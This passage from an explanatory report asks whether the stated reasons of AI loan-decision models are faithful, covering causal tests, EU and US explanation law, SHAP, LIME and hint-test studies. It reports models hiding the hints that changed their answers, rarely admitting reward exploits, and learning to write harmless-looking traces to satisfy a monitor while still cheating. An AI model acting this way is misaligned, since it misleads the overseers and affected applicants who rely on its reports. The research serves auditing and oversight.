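Neither the debt ratio nor the postcode meets the second condition alone. Changing both produces an approval, so the pair is the cause and each fact is part of it. The 2005 version also lets the investigator set other variables to values they did not have, within limits. If the investigator changes the postcode to one across town, lowering the debt ratio changes the decision, so the debt ratio counts as a cause by itself. Under either version, DEBT_RATIO identifies one contributing factor and omits another. The test for soundness should therefore include cases where the auditor changes the stated factor together with others.

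Now suppose the system works in two stages. The first declines anyone above the debt cap. The second runs only if the first lets an application through, and declines anyone from that district. The applicant failed at the first stage, so the postcode was only a backup, and the debt ratio is said to have pre-empted it. If the auditor lowers the debt ratio, the second stage still declines the applicant, and the debt ratio again seems to have had no effect.

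Halpern and Pearl's definition gives the right answer here because it covers intermediate steps as well as inputs. In the actual run, the second stage issued no refusal. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and lowers the debt ratio, the loan goes through, so the debt ratio is a cause of the refusal. Changing the postcode would not have affected the first stage, so the postcode is not a cause.

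The difference matters for the lender's ban because the first system used the postcode in this decision and the second did not, although the second would use it against the next applicant from that district with low debts. An investigator can't tell the two systems apart by changing the application, because both decline it unless the debt ratio and the postcode change together. In ordinary software, a log of which checks ran would show whether the system checked the postcode, but a language model's intermediate steps are in its activations, which an investigator who can only change the input won't see.

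Language models have redundant routes to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe cases where one route is blocked and another takes over, known as the Hydra effect. Yet they also treat a reasoning step as irrelevant if the model gives the same answer when the step is replaced with its negation. That conclusion doesn't follow if the model has a backup route, because the original step may have produced the answer the first time. A changed decision is therefore stronger evidence that a factor mattered than an unchanged decision is evidence that it didn't.

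Testing combinations of factors reduces this problem but soon becomes impractical. The four facts in the loan application, with one alternative value each, give 16 versions to run, and a form with 30 such fields would give more than a billion.

### How much detail a true explanation needs

A list of every activation behind the refusal would be accurate, but nobody could use it. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation can leave out most of the computation if it is a correct causal abstraction. A correct causal abstraction is a simpler model whose parts correspond to parts of the network, so that changing a part in one has the same effect as changing the corresponding part in the other.

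For the loan, the simpler model might read the debt ratio, choose the cap according to the time in the job, and decline if the ratio is above the cap. For an applicant with 24 months in the job, it predicts approval at a ratio of 42% and refusal at 46%. If the network behaves this way, and changing its internal value for the cap also has the predicted effect, the explanation is correct at the level of these three steps. The auditor does not have to know how the network represents each number.

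Zaman and Srivastava suggest that, in practice, an explanation needs only enough detail for an observer to predict the model's answer. They add that an explanation can meet this standard and still omit something that influenced the answer. For example, an observer who read "The applicant's financial risk is too high" would correctly predict a refusal. The statement may even be true of the computation, but the model's estimate of risk could include the postcode. A vague explanation can thus be sound because its broad terms cover a forbidden factor. To check compliance with the lender's ban on using the postcode, an auditor needs an explanation detailed enough to separate the postcode from the debt ratio.

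### The argument against reasoning traces as explanations

A reasoning trace offers more detail than a one-sentence rationale, and it comes before the decision. Barez and colleagues argue that it still does not explain the decision. Their argument has four premises:

1. An explanation has to be faithful. Its steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, and the text must disclose all the critical causes.
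2. Reasoning traces often fail to meet these requirements. Models have followed hints they did not mention, reached correct answers despite uncorrected errors in the trace, and used shortcuts that the trace left out.
3. The failures have a lasting cause. The network carries out many computations at once, while a text presents one step after another, so it can describe at most one of several routes to the answer.
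4. A reader cannot reliably spot the failures. An arithmetic error may be visible, but a coherent trace can conceal a shortcut that only an examination of the activations would reveal.

The paper concludes that a trace is not a sufficient explanation without additional verification, which is a more modest claim than its title suggests. It still recommends using traces for communication and monitoring.

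The third premise has the weakest support. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. Their own standard also allows an explanation to simplify, so leaving out parallel computations counts as a failure only when an omitted computation had an important effect. Their treatment of a fourth requirement, soundness, is also confusing. They use the term to mean that the reasoning should follow correct standards, such as those of logic or law. They first say soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report this accurately, but then include it among the conditions they consider jointly necessary. The conclusion doesn't depend on either point, because a trace alone is not enough if traces sometimes omit important causes and readers cannot tell when.

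Zaman and Srivastava challenge how researchers interpret the evidence for the second premise. If a trace omits a hint that changed the answer, it may be incomplete without being wrong about the factors it mentions. This is a fair criticism of studies that infer unfaithfulness from omission alone. But if the postcode affected the refusal, the lender still broke its rule, whether one calls the trace unfaithful or incomplete.

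Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces. They found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's computation. In law and finance, 3 of 13 papers did so. A manual check of 100 papers gave a false-positive rate of 14.3%, so the true share may be lower.

Another objection is that faithfulness is too strict a standard, since people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply that investigators can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, and that training can push a model to hide its aims. They add that we may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain. This last point is of little use to a lender that rents a closed-weight model, because the lender can't see the activations.

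### Traces as working memory

Another reply is that a trace is part of the computation and so should not be judged as a report. A network can perform only a limited number of successive steps for each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If the applicant had listed eleven debts with different payment schedules, the model might have to write subtotals to calculate the ratio. A wrong subtotal would then lead to a wrong ratio, so the trace would be a cause of the decision.

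Barez and colleagues accept that this happens in some complex tasks and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. But text can help a model even when the model doesn't follow the reasoning written in it. In experiments they cite, models solved some problems better when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Other models trained on corrupted reasoning steps performed about as well as models trained on correct ones.

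The original loan application is also an easy problem. The debt ratio is already on the form, and the model probably doesn't need written working to compare 42% with 40%. It might reach the same decision without the trace, in which case the reply offers little reassurance.

Even a trace that the model uses can leave out a cause. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the sentence about religion may have influenced which argument the model wrote about the debt ratio, and the decision may have depended on that argument. Zaman and Srivastava found that traces could carry part of a hint's effect without naming the hint. They take this as evidence that traces are not mere rationalisations, but it also means that a postcode can influence a decision through a trace that never mentions it.

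### Monitorability

For some purposes, an observer doesn't need to know the true cause of each decision. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace. The property could be whether an agent is cheating on a test, or whether the loan model is using postcodes. The trace can be incomplete or give the wrong reasons, as long as it contains enough clues to that property. If the model's traces became noticeably longer whenever the postcode affected a refusal, a monitor could use their length as a clue.

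Suppose the postcode affected 100 of the lender's last 1,000 refusals, and the trace mentions it in 60 of those and in 9 of the other 900. A monitor that flags every mention would catch 60% of the affected refusals, and 60 of its 69 alarms (87%) would be correct. The lender would quickly learn that it had a problem. But 40 of the 931 refusals without an alarm (about 4%) would still have depended on the postcode, so an applicant whose trace doesn't mention the postcode could not rule out that it affected their refusal.

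Monitoring a model's reasoning trace probably works better for behaviour that requires planning, since the model may be unable to carry out a long plan without writing some of it down. The agents in the July attack wrote out extensive reasoning of this kind. Refusing someone because of their postcode takes no planning, so the trace may not show that reason.

Developers can also lose monitorability through their own choices. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarises four risks that Tomek Korbak and colleagues identified in 2025:

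- Training that rewards only correct outcomes may lead models to write traces people can't read.
- Training on the trace itself, for example to make it shorter or tidier, can separate it from the computation.
- Training on final answers can also alter the trace, because the same weights produce both.
- New kinds of model may reason in their activations without writing any text.

Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning traces that satisfied a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking traces while it continued to cheat. Similarly, if a lender penalised every mention of the postcode during training, its model could trigger fewer alarms but still refuse the same applicants.

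## Reasons given to the person affected: the law and computed reason codes

A rejected applicant normally gets a letter rather than a reasoning trace. The law could require the letter to list the data the lender held, to justify the refusal under the lender's policy, or to state what caused it. For this loan, the applicant would learn whether the postcode contributed only if the letter stated the cause.

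### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that it does.

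The dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. It told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that had to enforce her rights saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts.

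The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the real profiling had produced a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet reported, the company had to explain how it reached the real result.

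The word "actually" rules out a bare justification. If the lender tells the applicant that it compares debt payments with a cap, it is describing its written policy, which is not the procedure the model applied if the model also responded to the postcode. The judgment treats the record separately, because people can obtain their stored data under the general right of access in the same article. Article 15(1)(h) therefore comes closest to requiring disclosure of the cause, although the judgment sets no test for it.

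How close it comes depends on how much detail a national court requires. According to the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. On the narrowest reading, the lender could comply by listing all four facts, since the model received all four. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release is not binding.

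The judgment suggests that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the person's result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and Langenbucher argues in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* that it might suit the ruling.

CK may still be unable to check what the company tells her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not give her a general right to that material. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority could use that access to test the explanation, but the judgment does not require it to.

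Article 15(1)(h) is also tied to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender whose employee signs each refusal might argue that it does not apply. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court read this condition broadly, holding that an agency's score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, sets a lower threshold. Under Article 18(8), consumers can request a clear explanation whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Article 18(3) requires lenders to base the assessment on financial and economic circumstances that are necessary and proportionate, so an EU lender might find it hard to defend using a postcode even if its own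 policy allowed it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right to people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output. They can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A lender could describe the system's role without knowing which inputs affected the model's output. "Main elements" could mean either the stated grounds or the factors that determined the outcome.

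Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the article leaves credit scoring to the directive. The article would still matter to someone rejected by a hiring system. The law that postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 may not have changed the article's starting date, because those duties are in a different chapter of the Act.

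### The US duty to give principal reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

The official commentary to the US Regulation B says the reasons must describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If the postcode was a principal reason for the refusal, a notice that gave only the debt ratio would break this rule. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

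The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two circulars applying these rules to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not pick reasons from its sample form if those reasons do not accurately reflect why they refused credit.

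The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars only interpreted existing rules, so the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary still apply, including to lenders that use complex models. Those lenders no longer have an official statement of how the agency would apply the rules to such models.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

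Colorado replaced its earlier AI law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) summarises the new duties. When automated technology materially influences a consequential decision and the outcome is adverse for a person, the company must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask for certain personal data, correct errors, and request meaningful human review where that is commercially reasonable.

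For now, a federal court order limits enforcement by the state's attorney general. The order covers alleged violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a planned request for an injunction, but it does not invalidate the law.

The same compliance date applies to California's rules for companies that already use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions in areas such as lending and employment. People can request information about the technology's logic and, with some exceptions, opt out. An employee counts as a human decision-maker only if they understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who sees only the rationale about debt payments would probably not qualify. Many loan applications will fall outside these rules, though, because California's privacy statute exempts personal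 information covered by a federal financial privacy law.

Colorado's duty to describe the technology's role resembles part of Article 86. A letter could accurately state that a language model assessed the application and an employee approved the result, and still give no reason for the refusal. For lenders, the federal duty to give principal reasons remains more demanding on that point.

### How a scorecard produces reason codes

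When a language model fills in a reason code, it chooses the code in the same way as any other token. Lenders that use a conventional scoring model instead calculate the codes from the score. The simplest such model is a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. Suppose a lender requires 95 points and the applicant gets 65:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
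|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 32 | 12 | 45 | 25 |
| Time in job | 15 | 33 | 18 | 35 | 20 |
| Income | 30 | 31 | 1 | 38 | 8 |

The lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from an average, ranks the gaps, and reports the largest as reason codes. The average can cover either applicants who just passed or all applicants. The commentary to Regulation B accepts both, as well as any method that gives substantially similar results. In this case, the applicant's main weakness is the short time in the job when compared with people who just passed, but the debt ratio when compared with all applicants. Both rankings are correct, so the order of the reasons partly depends on which comparison the lender chooses.

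The gaps also do not show what would have secured the loan. Matching the just-passed average on only debt ratio or only time in job would leave the applicant's total below 95, while matching it on both would bring the total to exactly 95. A letter that gave only the largest gap might lead the applicant to fix one problem and be refused again.

### Dividing a score with Shapley values

A scorecard gives the same points for a given debt ratio regardless of the other facts. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so there is no fixed number of points to compare. Feature attribution methods divide such a model's score among its input features. One of the best-known methods uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants.

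Suppose a model estimates the risk that the applicant will default. An investigator can "remove" a factor by replacing it with a reference value, such as a typical debt ratio or postcode. The model then gives these results:

- neither factor: 0.2
- high debt ratio alone: 0.5
- postcode alone: 0.6
- both: 0.7

The two factors together raise the risk by 0.5. To divide that increase between them, the investigator adds them one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages each factor's contribution.

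| Order | Debt ratio adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Postcode first | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The shares are 0.2 for the debt ratio and 0.3 for the postcode, and they add up to the increase of 0.5. For n factors, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is any group of factors that does not include factor i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's score with only that group present. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. On a scorecard the order makes no difference, so with the average applicant as the reference, each factor's share is the gap in the table's last column.

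The shares divide a score, but the applicant received a decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.55. Without the high debt ratio the risk is 0.6, so the lender still refuses. Without the postcode it is 0.5, and the lender approves. The debt ratio has a positive share, yet removing it changes nothing. Other cut-offs give different results:

| Refuse above | Debt ratio removed (0.6) | Postcode removed (0.5) | Both removed (0.2) |
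|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The shares are 0.2 and 0.3 in every row because the calculation does not use the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.45, either factor is enough for a refusal, but at 0.65 a refusal requires both.

A lender that turned these shares into reason codes would have to put the postcode first. If its fixed list had no code for the postcode, the notice would show DEBT_RATIO instead, even though a typical debt ratio would not have changed the decision at a cut-off of 0.55. The calculation would be correct, but the notice would omit the principal reason.

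### SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations

In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a set of methods for applying Shapley values to machine-learning models. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of factors, so SHAP often estimates each factor's share from a sample of combinations. To remove a factor, it commonly replaces the applicant's value with values from other applicants. This can pair one person's income with another's debt payments, so the model may score combinations that no real applicant could have.

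LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, examines how the model behaves near one application. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the procedure. The software creates altered versions of the application, gets the model's score for each, and fits a linear formula to the scores:

g = w₀ + w₁ · (high debt ratio) + w₂ · (postcode)

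Each factor is 1 if present and 0 if removed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are the explanation. LIME usually gives versions close to the original more influence on the fit. Suppose the version with both factors removed is so far from the original that it hardly counts. The formula then fits the other three scores, which gives w₁ = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It predicts a risk of 0.4 for someone with neither factor, but the model gives 0.2. If all four versions counted equally, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.3, the same as the Shapley values.

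A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision. With a cut-off of 0.55, changing the postcode is enough. Larger changes to other facts, such as a much higher income, might also work, so the explanation depends on how the software measures the size of a change. It is not obvious whether moving across town is a smaller change than earning another 5,000 euros.

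Some software searches only for changes the applicant could make, an approach known as recourse. This helps someone who plans to apply again. But the software might skip the postcode, because people cannot easily move house, and recommend a higher income instead. That advice could be correct and still hide the fact that the lender broke its own rule.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the loan |
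|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much of the difference from the reference score does each factor account for? | Debt ratio 0.2, postcode 0.3 |
| LIME | How does the score change with each factor near this application? | Debt ratio 0.1, postcode 0.2 |
| Counterfactual | What small change would have reversed the decision? | A different postcode |

The suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment matches the counterfactual question of whether a different input would have changed the outcome. The US duty to give principal reasons seems closer to ranking factors by their share of the result, although such a ranking can include a factor that made no difference to the outcome. A lender that computed both the counterfactual and the ranking could notice when they conflict.

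None of the three methods requires access to the model's weights, so a lender could in principle use them on a closed-weight language model by changing the application and recording the probability of "decline". If the provider does not return probabilities, the lender would have to estimate them from repeated runs.

### Disagreement between methods

In a 2022 paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, how to rank them, and whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Data scientists in the study tended to resolve these disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

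Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the loan example, 0.1 and 0.2 are both correct figures for the debt ratio, because one measures its effect when the postcode is present and the other averages its effect over both orders. The problem arises when a lender reports one of these figures as "the" importance of the debt ratio without saying what it measures.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that small changes to an input can alter the explanation, and that this instability is unavoidable when a simple model approximates a complex one. This is a fair objection to LIME, which relies on such an approximation. It applies less to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered application and see whether the decision changes.

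Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring* that current rules do not specify what makes an explanation sufficient or how to verify that it matches the model. The methods allow several plausible explanations of the same decision, so a lender free to choose the method and the reference applicant could pick the explanation that looks best. Companies can also manipulate explanations to make a forbidden factor appear harmless.

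### Models simple enough to be their own explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using interpretable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She reasoned that if an explanation always matched the model, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group they are in.

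Rudin also argued that for data in well-defined fields, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones after careful preparation of the data. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and criminal history, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

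The loan in this example suits her argument unusually well, because the lender's policy is already an interpretable model. A program of a few lines could compare the debt ratio with the correct cap, and anyone could see that it never reads the postcode. The lender could still use a language model to extract the figures from payslips and bank statements. An auditor would then have to check those figures, which is much easier than finding out why a language model declined an application.

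One reply is that many decisions depend on information that does not fit into structured fields. A bank may want to consider an applicant's letter about a period of illness, and no short list of rules can do that. Rudin's claim about accuracy concerns structured data, so it does not settle this case. Extracting facts from the text and then applying rules to them helps only when someone can write the rules.

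Górski objects that interpretability depends on the reader. A statistician can follow a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight and converts the total into a probability, but most borrowers cannot. He cites research in which banks used interpretable models mainly to help their own staff improve them. This weakens the claim that applicants can understand such a model without a separate explanation, but not Rudin's case for auditors, who can read the weights directly.

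An interpretable model can also be wrong or unfair. It might use the branch where someone opened their account, which could stand in for their postcode. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender can usually train many models that perform almost equally well but disagree about particular people. Rudin had used the same fact to argue that one of those models is probably simple. An interpretable model shows the applicant how the lender reached its decision, but not whether another equally good model would have approved the loan.

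### Explanations that comply without informing

Several papers from 2026 argue that companies can satisfy explanation rules without telling people anything useful. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". In his view, technical explanations serve developers, and an applicant who receives a list of weights cannot act on it. He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers saw text with the most influential passages highlighted but did not know how to interpret it.

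He is right about raw weights, because a letter saying that the postcode added 0.3 to someone's risk would mean little without explaining the reference value. But the studies tested lawyers, not borrowers, and highlighted text is only one format. A technical method can also produce a statement such as "We would have approved this application from a different address", which requires no mathematics to understand.

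Górski wants companies to provide a justification instead, with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. He compares this to a court judgment, since nobody expects a judge to report their brain activity. The lender could justify the loan refusal well, and the applicant could dispute any figure in the justification. But it would leave out the postcode, so the applicant would have no reason to ask about it.

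A justification therefore belongs in the letter, but it cannot replace an account of what the system "actually applied". Górski's article builds on the SCHUFA case and does not discuss the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. He also suggests that a language model could draft the justification from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to catch errors. The lender would then have a second stated reason to check against the actual cause of the decision.

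*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* makes a different complaint, that explanation rights are weak because they do not require the explanation to be faithful to the model, citing a 2017 article on data protection law. The 2025 judgment has since made part of this argument out of date, because a company that describes a procedure it did not apply has not complied with the GDPR. There is still no agreed way to prove that a company has done this.

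In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben and colleagues define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an otherwise identical applicant with 15 months in the job would have received the loan. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the model made a mistake with one of them. But the mistake may have been approving the other applicant, so the refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a set of facts sufficient to keep the decision the same across similar applications. At best, these methods reveal that the model made an error on this application or a similar one.

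They identify three kinds of evidence that would provide stronger grounds:

- Incorrect data. The lender may have counted a debt twice, and the corrected ratio of 38% would lead the model to approve.
- Evidence that the model did not consider. The applicant may have a guarantor, for example, but the form had no field for one.
- Disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains ten, and six decline the applicant while four approve. If refusal is correct, four models are wrong, and if approval is correct, six are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person.

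The last calculation assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used and that the applicant's data are correct. It also concerns models trained for the task, so it does not directly apply to a lender that rents a single general-purpose language model.

Freiesleben and colleagues define a correct decision by whether the applicant would repay, or by whether the data support that prediction. The ban on using the postcode applies regardless of either. If changing only the postcode reliably reverses the refusal, the lender has broken its policy even if the applicant would have defaulted. A counterfactual can provide strong grounds for a complaint in this case, although it could not show that the model misjudged the risk.

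The applicant would need to know about that counterfactual, and the lender has little incentive to volunteer it. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which would let people submit a limited number of altered applications to the model. An applicant who suspected that the postcode had affected the decision could then change it and see the result. The lender would need the original version of the model to run these tests.

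*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks existing model-agnostic explanation methods by how well properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity match the Act's requirements. It also notes that a legal explanation may address an average customer and need not suit every individual. The ranking could help a lender choose a method, but a method with good properties can still give a wrong account of a particular refusal.

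Franke (2025) proposes an intermediary between consumers and scoring companies, and Bauer and colleagues also favour this approach. The intermediary would translate the behaviour of confidential models into standard disclosures for consumers and supervisors. If it could also run those models on altered applications, it could check a lender's stated reasons without revealing trade secrets to the applicant.

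## Testing stated reasons by changing the input

Researchers can also use an intervention to test a model's stated reasons, by checking whether the explanation mentions what changed the decision. In the best-known version, the hint test, they add a hint to the input themselves, so they know what a complete explanation should mention.

### How a hint test works

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
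2. Ask again with a hint towards a different option, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the questions where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations for those answers mention the hint.

The share in the last step is called the mention rate. The hint usually points to a wrong option, so better reasoning is unlikely to have caused the change.

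Suppose researchers ask 100 questions, and 30 answers move to the hinted option. Six of those 30 explanations mention the hint, a mention rate of 20%. But a model's answers also vary between runs for reasons unconnected with the hint. In a control run, the researchers ask the questions a second time without it, and 5 answers move to the option the hint would have named. Chance therefore probably accounts for about 5 of the 30 changes. An explanation has no reason to mention a hint that made no difference, so the researchers leave those 5 out:

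6 / (30 − 5) = 24%

This assumes that all six mentions come from answers the hint actually changed. The 5 is also a rough figure. Observing 5 changes in 100 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 2% to 11%, so the corrected mention rate could be between 21% and 32%.

Researchers have to ask each question many times, with and without the hint, because a single control run can't show which answers changed by chance. If the model picks option B in 2 of 50 runs without the hint and in 40 of 50 with it, the hint clearly affects the answer to that question. If B goes from 20 runs to 22, there is little evidence that the hint had any effect, and an explanation that leaves it out may be accurate.

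Researchers can also estimate, without a control run, how many answers switch to the hinted option by chance. With four options per question, two are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If 10 answers in total switch to those two, about 5 probably switch to the hinted option by chance as well. This works only if random changes spread evenly over the options, but some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

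### Turpin in 2023 and Chen in 2025

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added features to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an opinion from an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention these features.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, adding six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. Training that rewarded only correct outcomes modestly increased how often models mentioned hints, before the gains levelled off. In a separate test, models that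 learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

### Two replications with different denominators

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs in total. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the option named in a text hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning trace in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

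Young also scored the same cases a second way. Software first searched for keywords such as "professor", and three other language models voted on the traces where it found none. This method gave 82.6% overall, and the results for individual hints differed much more:

| Hint | What the model reads | Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
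| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt contain this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to position A, changed too few answers to include. Young concludes that models acknowledge hints least often when the hints apply social pressure, as the consistency and sycophancy hints do. This conclusion depends on the scoring method, because the sycophancy hint has the second-lowest rate under one method and the highest under the other. The keyword search passes a trace that mentions the professor and then argues from chemistry, while Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

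In the published figures, the ranking of the models changes with the scoring method, although Young describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with the keyword method and seventh with Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Sonnet 4, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and Young thinks the more explicit hints are part of the reason. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the 10,276 cases may be changes that happened by chance.

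Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a lender that stores only the short rationale would miss most of these acknowledgments.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full study included 9,154 trials, run in December 2025 on 11 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

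These figures can't be compared with Young's, because Mehta counted every trial that contained a hint, including those where the model ignored it. A model that solves the problem correctly despite a wrong hint has no influence to report. In the main experiment, 1,281 answers matched the hint, and 899 of those responses (70%) acknowledged it. But some of them came from trials in which Mehta had told the models to look for hints, so the 70% doesn't measure ordinary behaviour. Unless the same questions are also run with no hint, we can't tell how many models would have picked the wrong option anyway.

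After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints, and in the ordinary condition it said yes 99.4% of the time. This doesn't establish Mehta's inference that models see hints and deliberately leave them out. The follow-up came in the same conversation, so the model could have found the hint in its context only after being asked. Mehta acknowledges that the question itself may have prompted the yes.

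Telling models to report any hints raised the mention rate to 100% in the main experiment. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, the scoring software counted 68.2% of 220 responses as reporting one. Some of these may be errors, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also appear in "I notice no hints." In another experiment, accuracy was 27.7% with the instruction and 43.6% without it, and models chose the hinted option in 53.2% of trials with the instruction and 29.5% without it. The questions were not matched between conditions, which may explain part of these differences. A lender that adds "list everything that influenced you" to its prompt would need to check whether the instruction changes its decisions.

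### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

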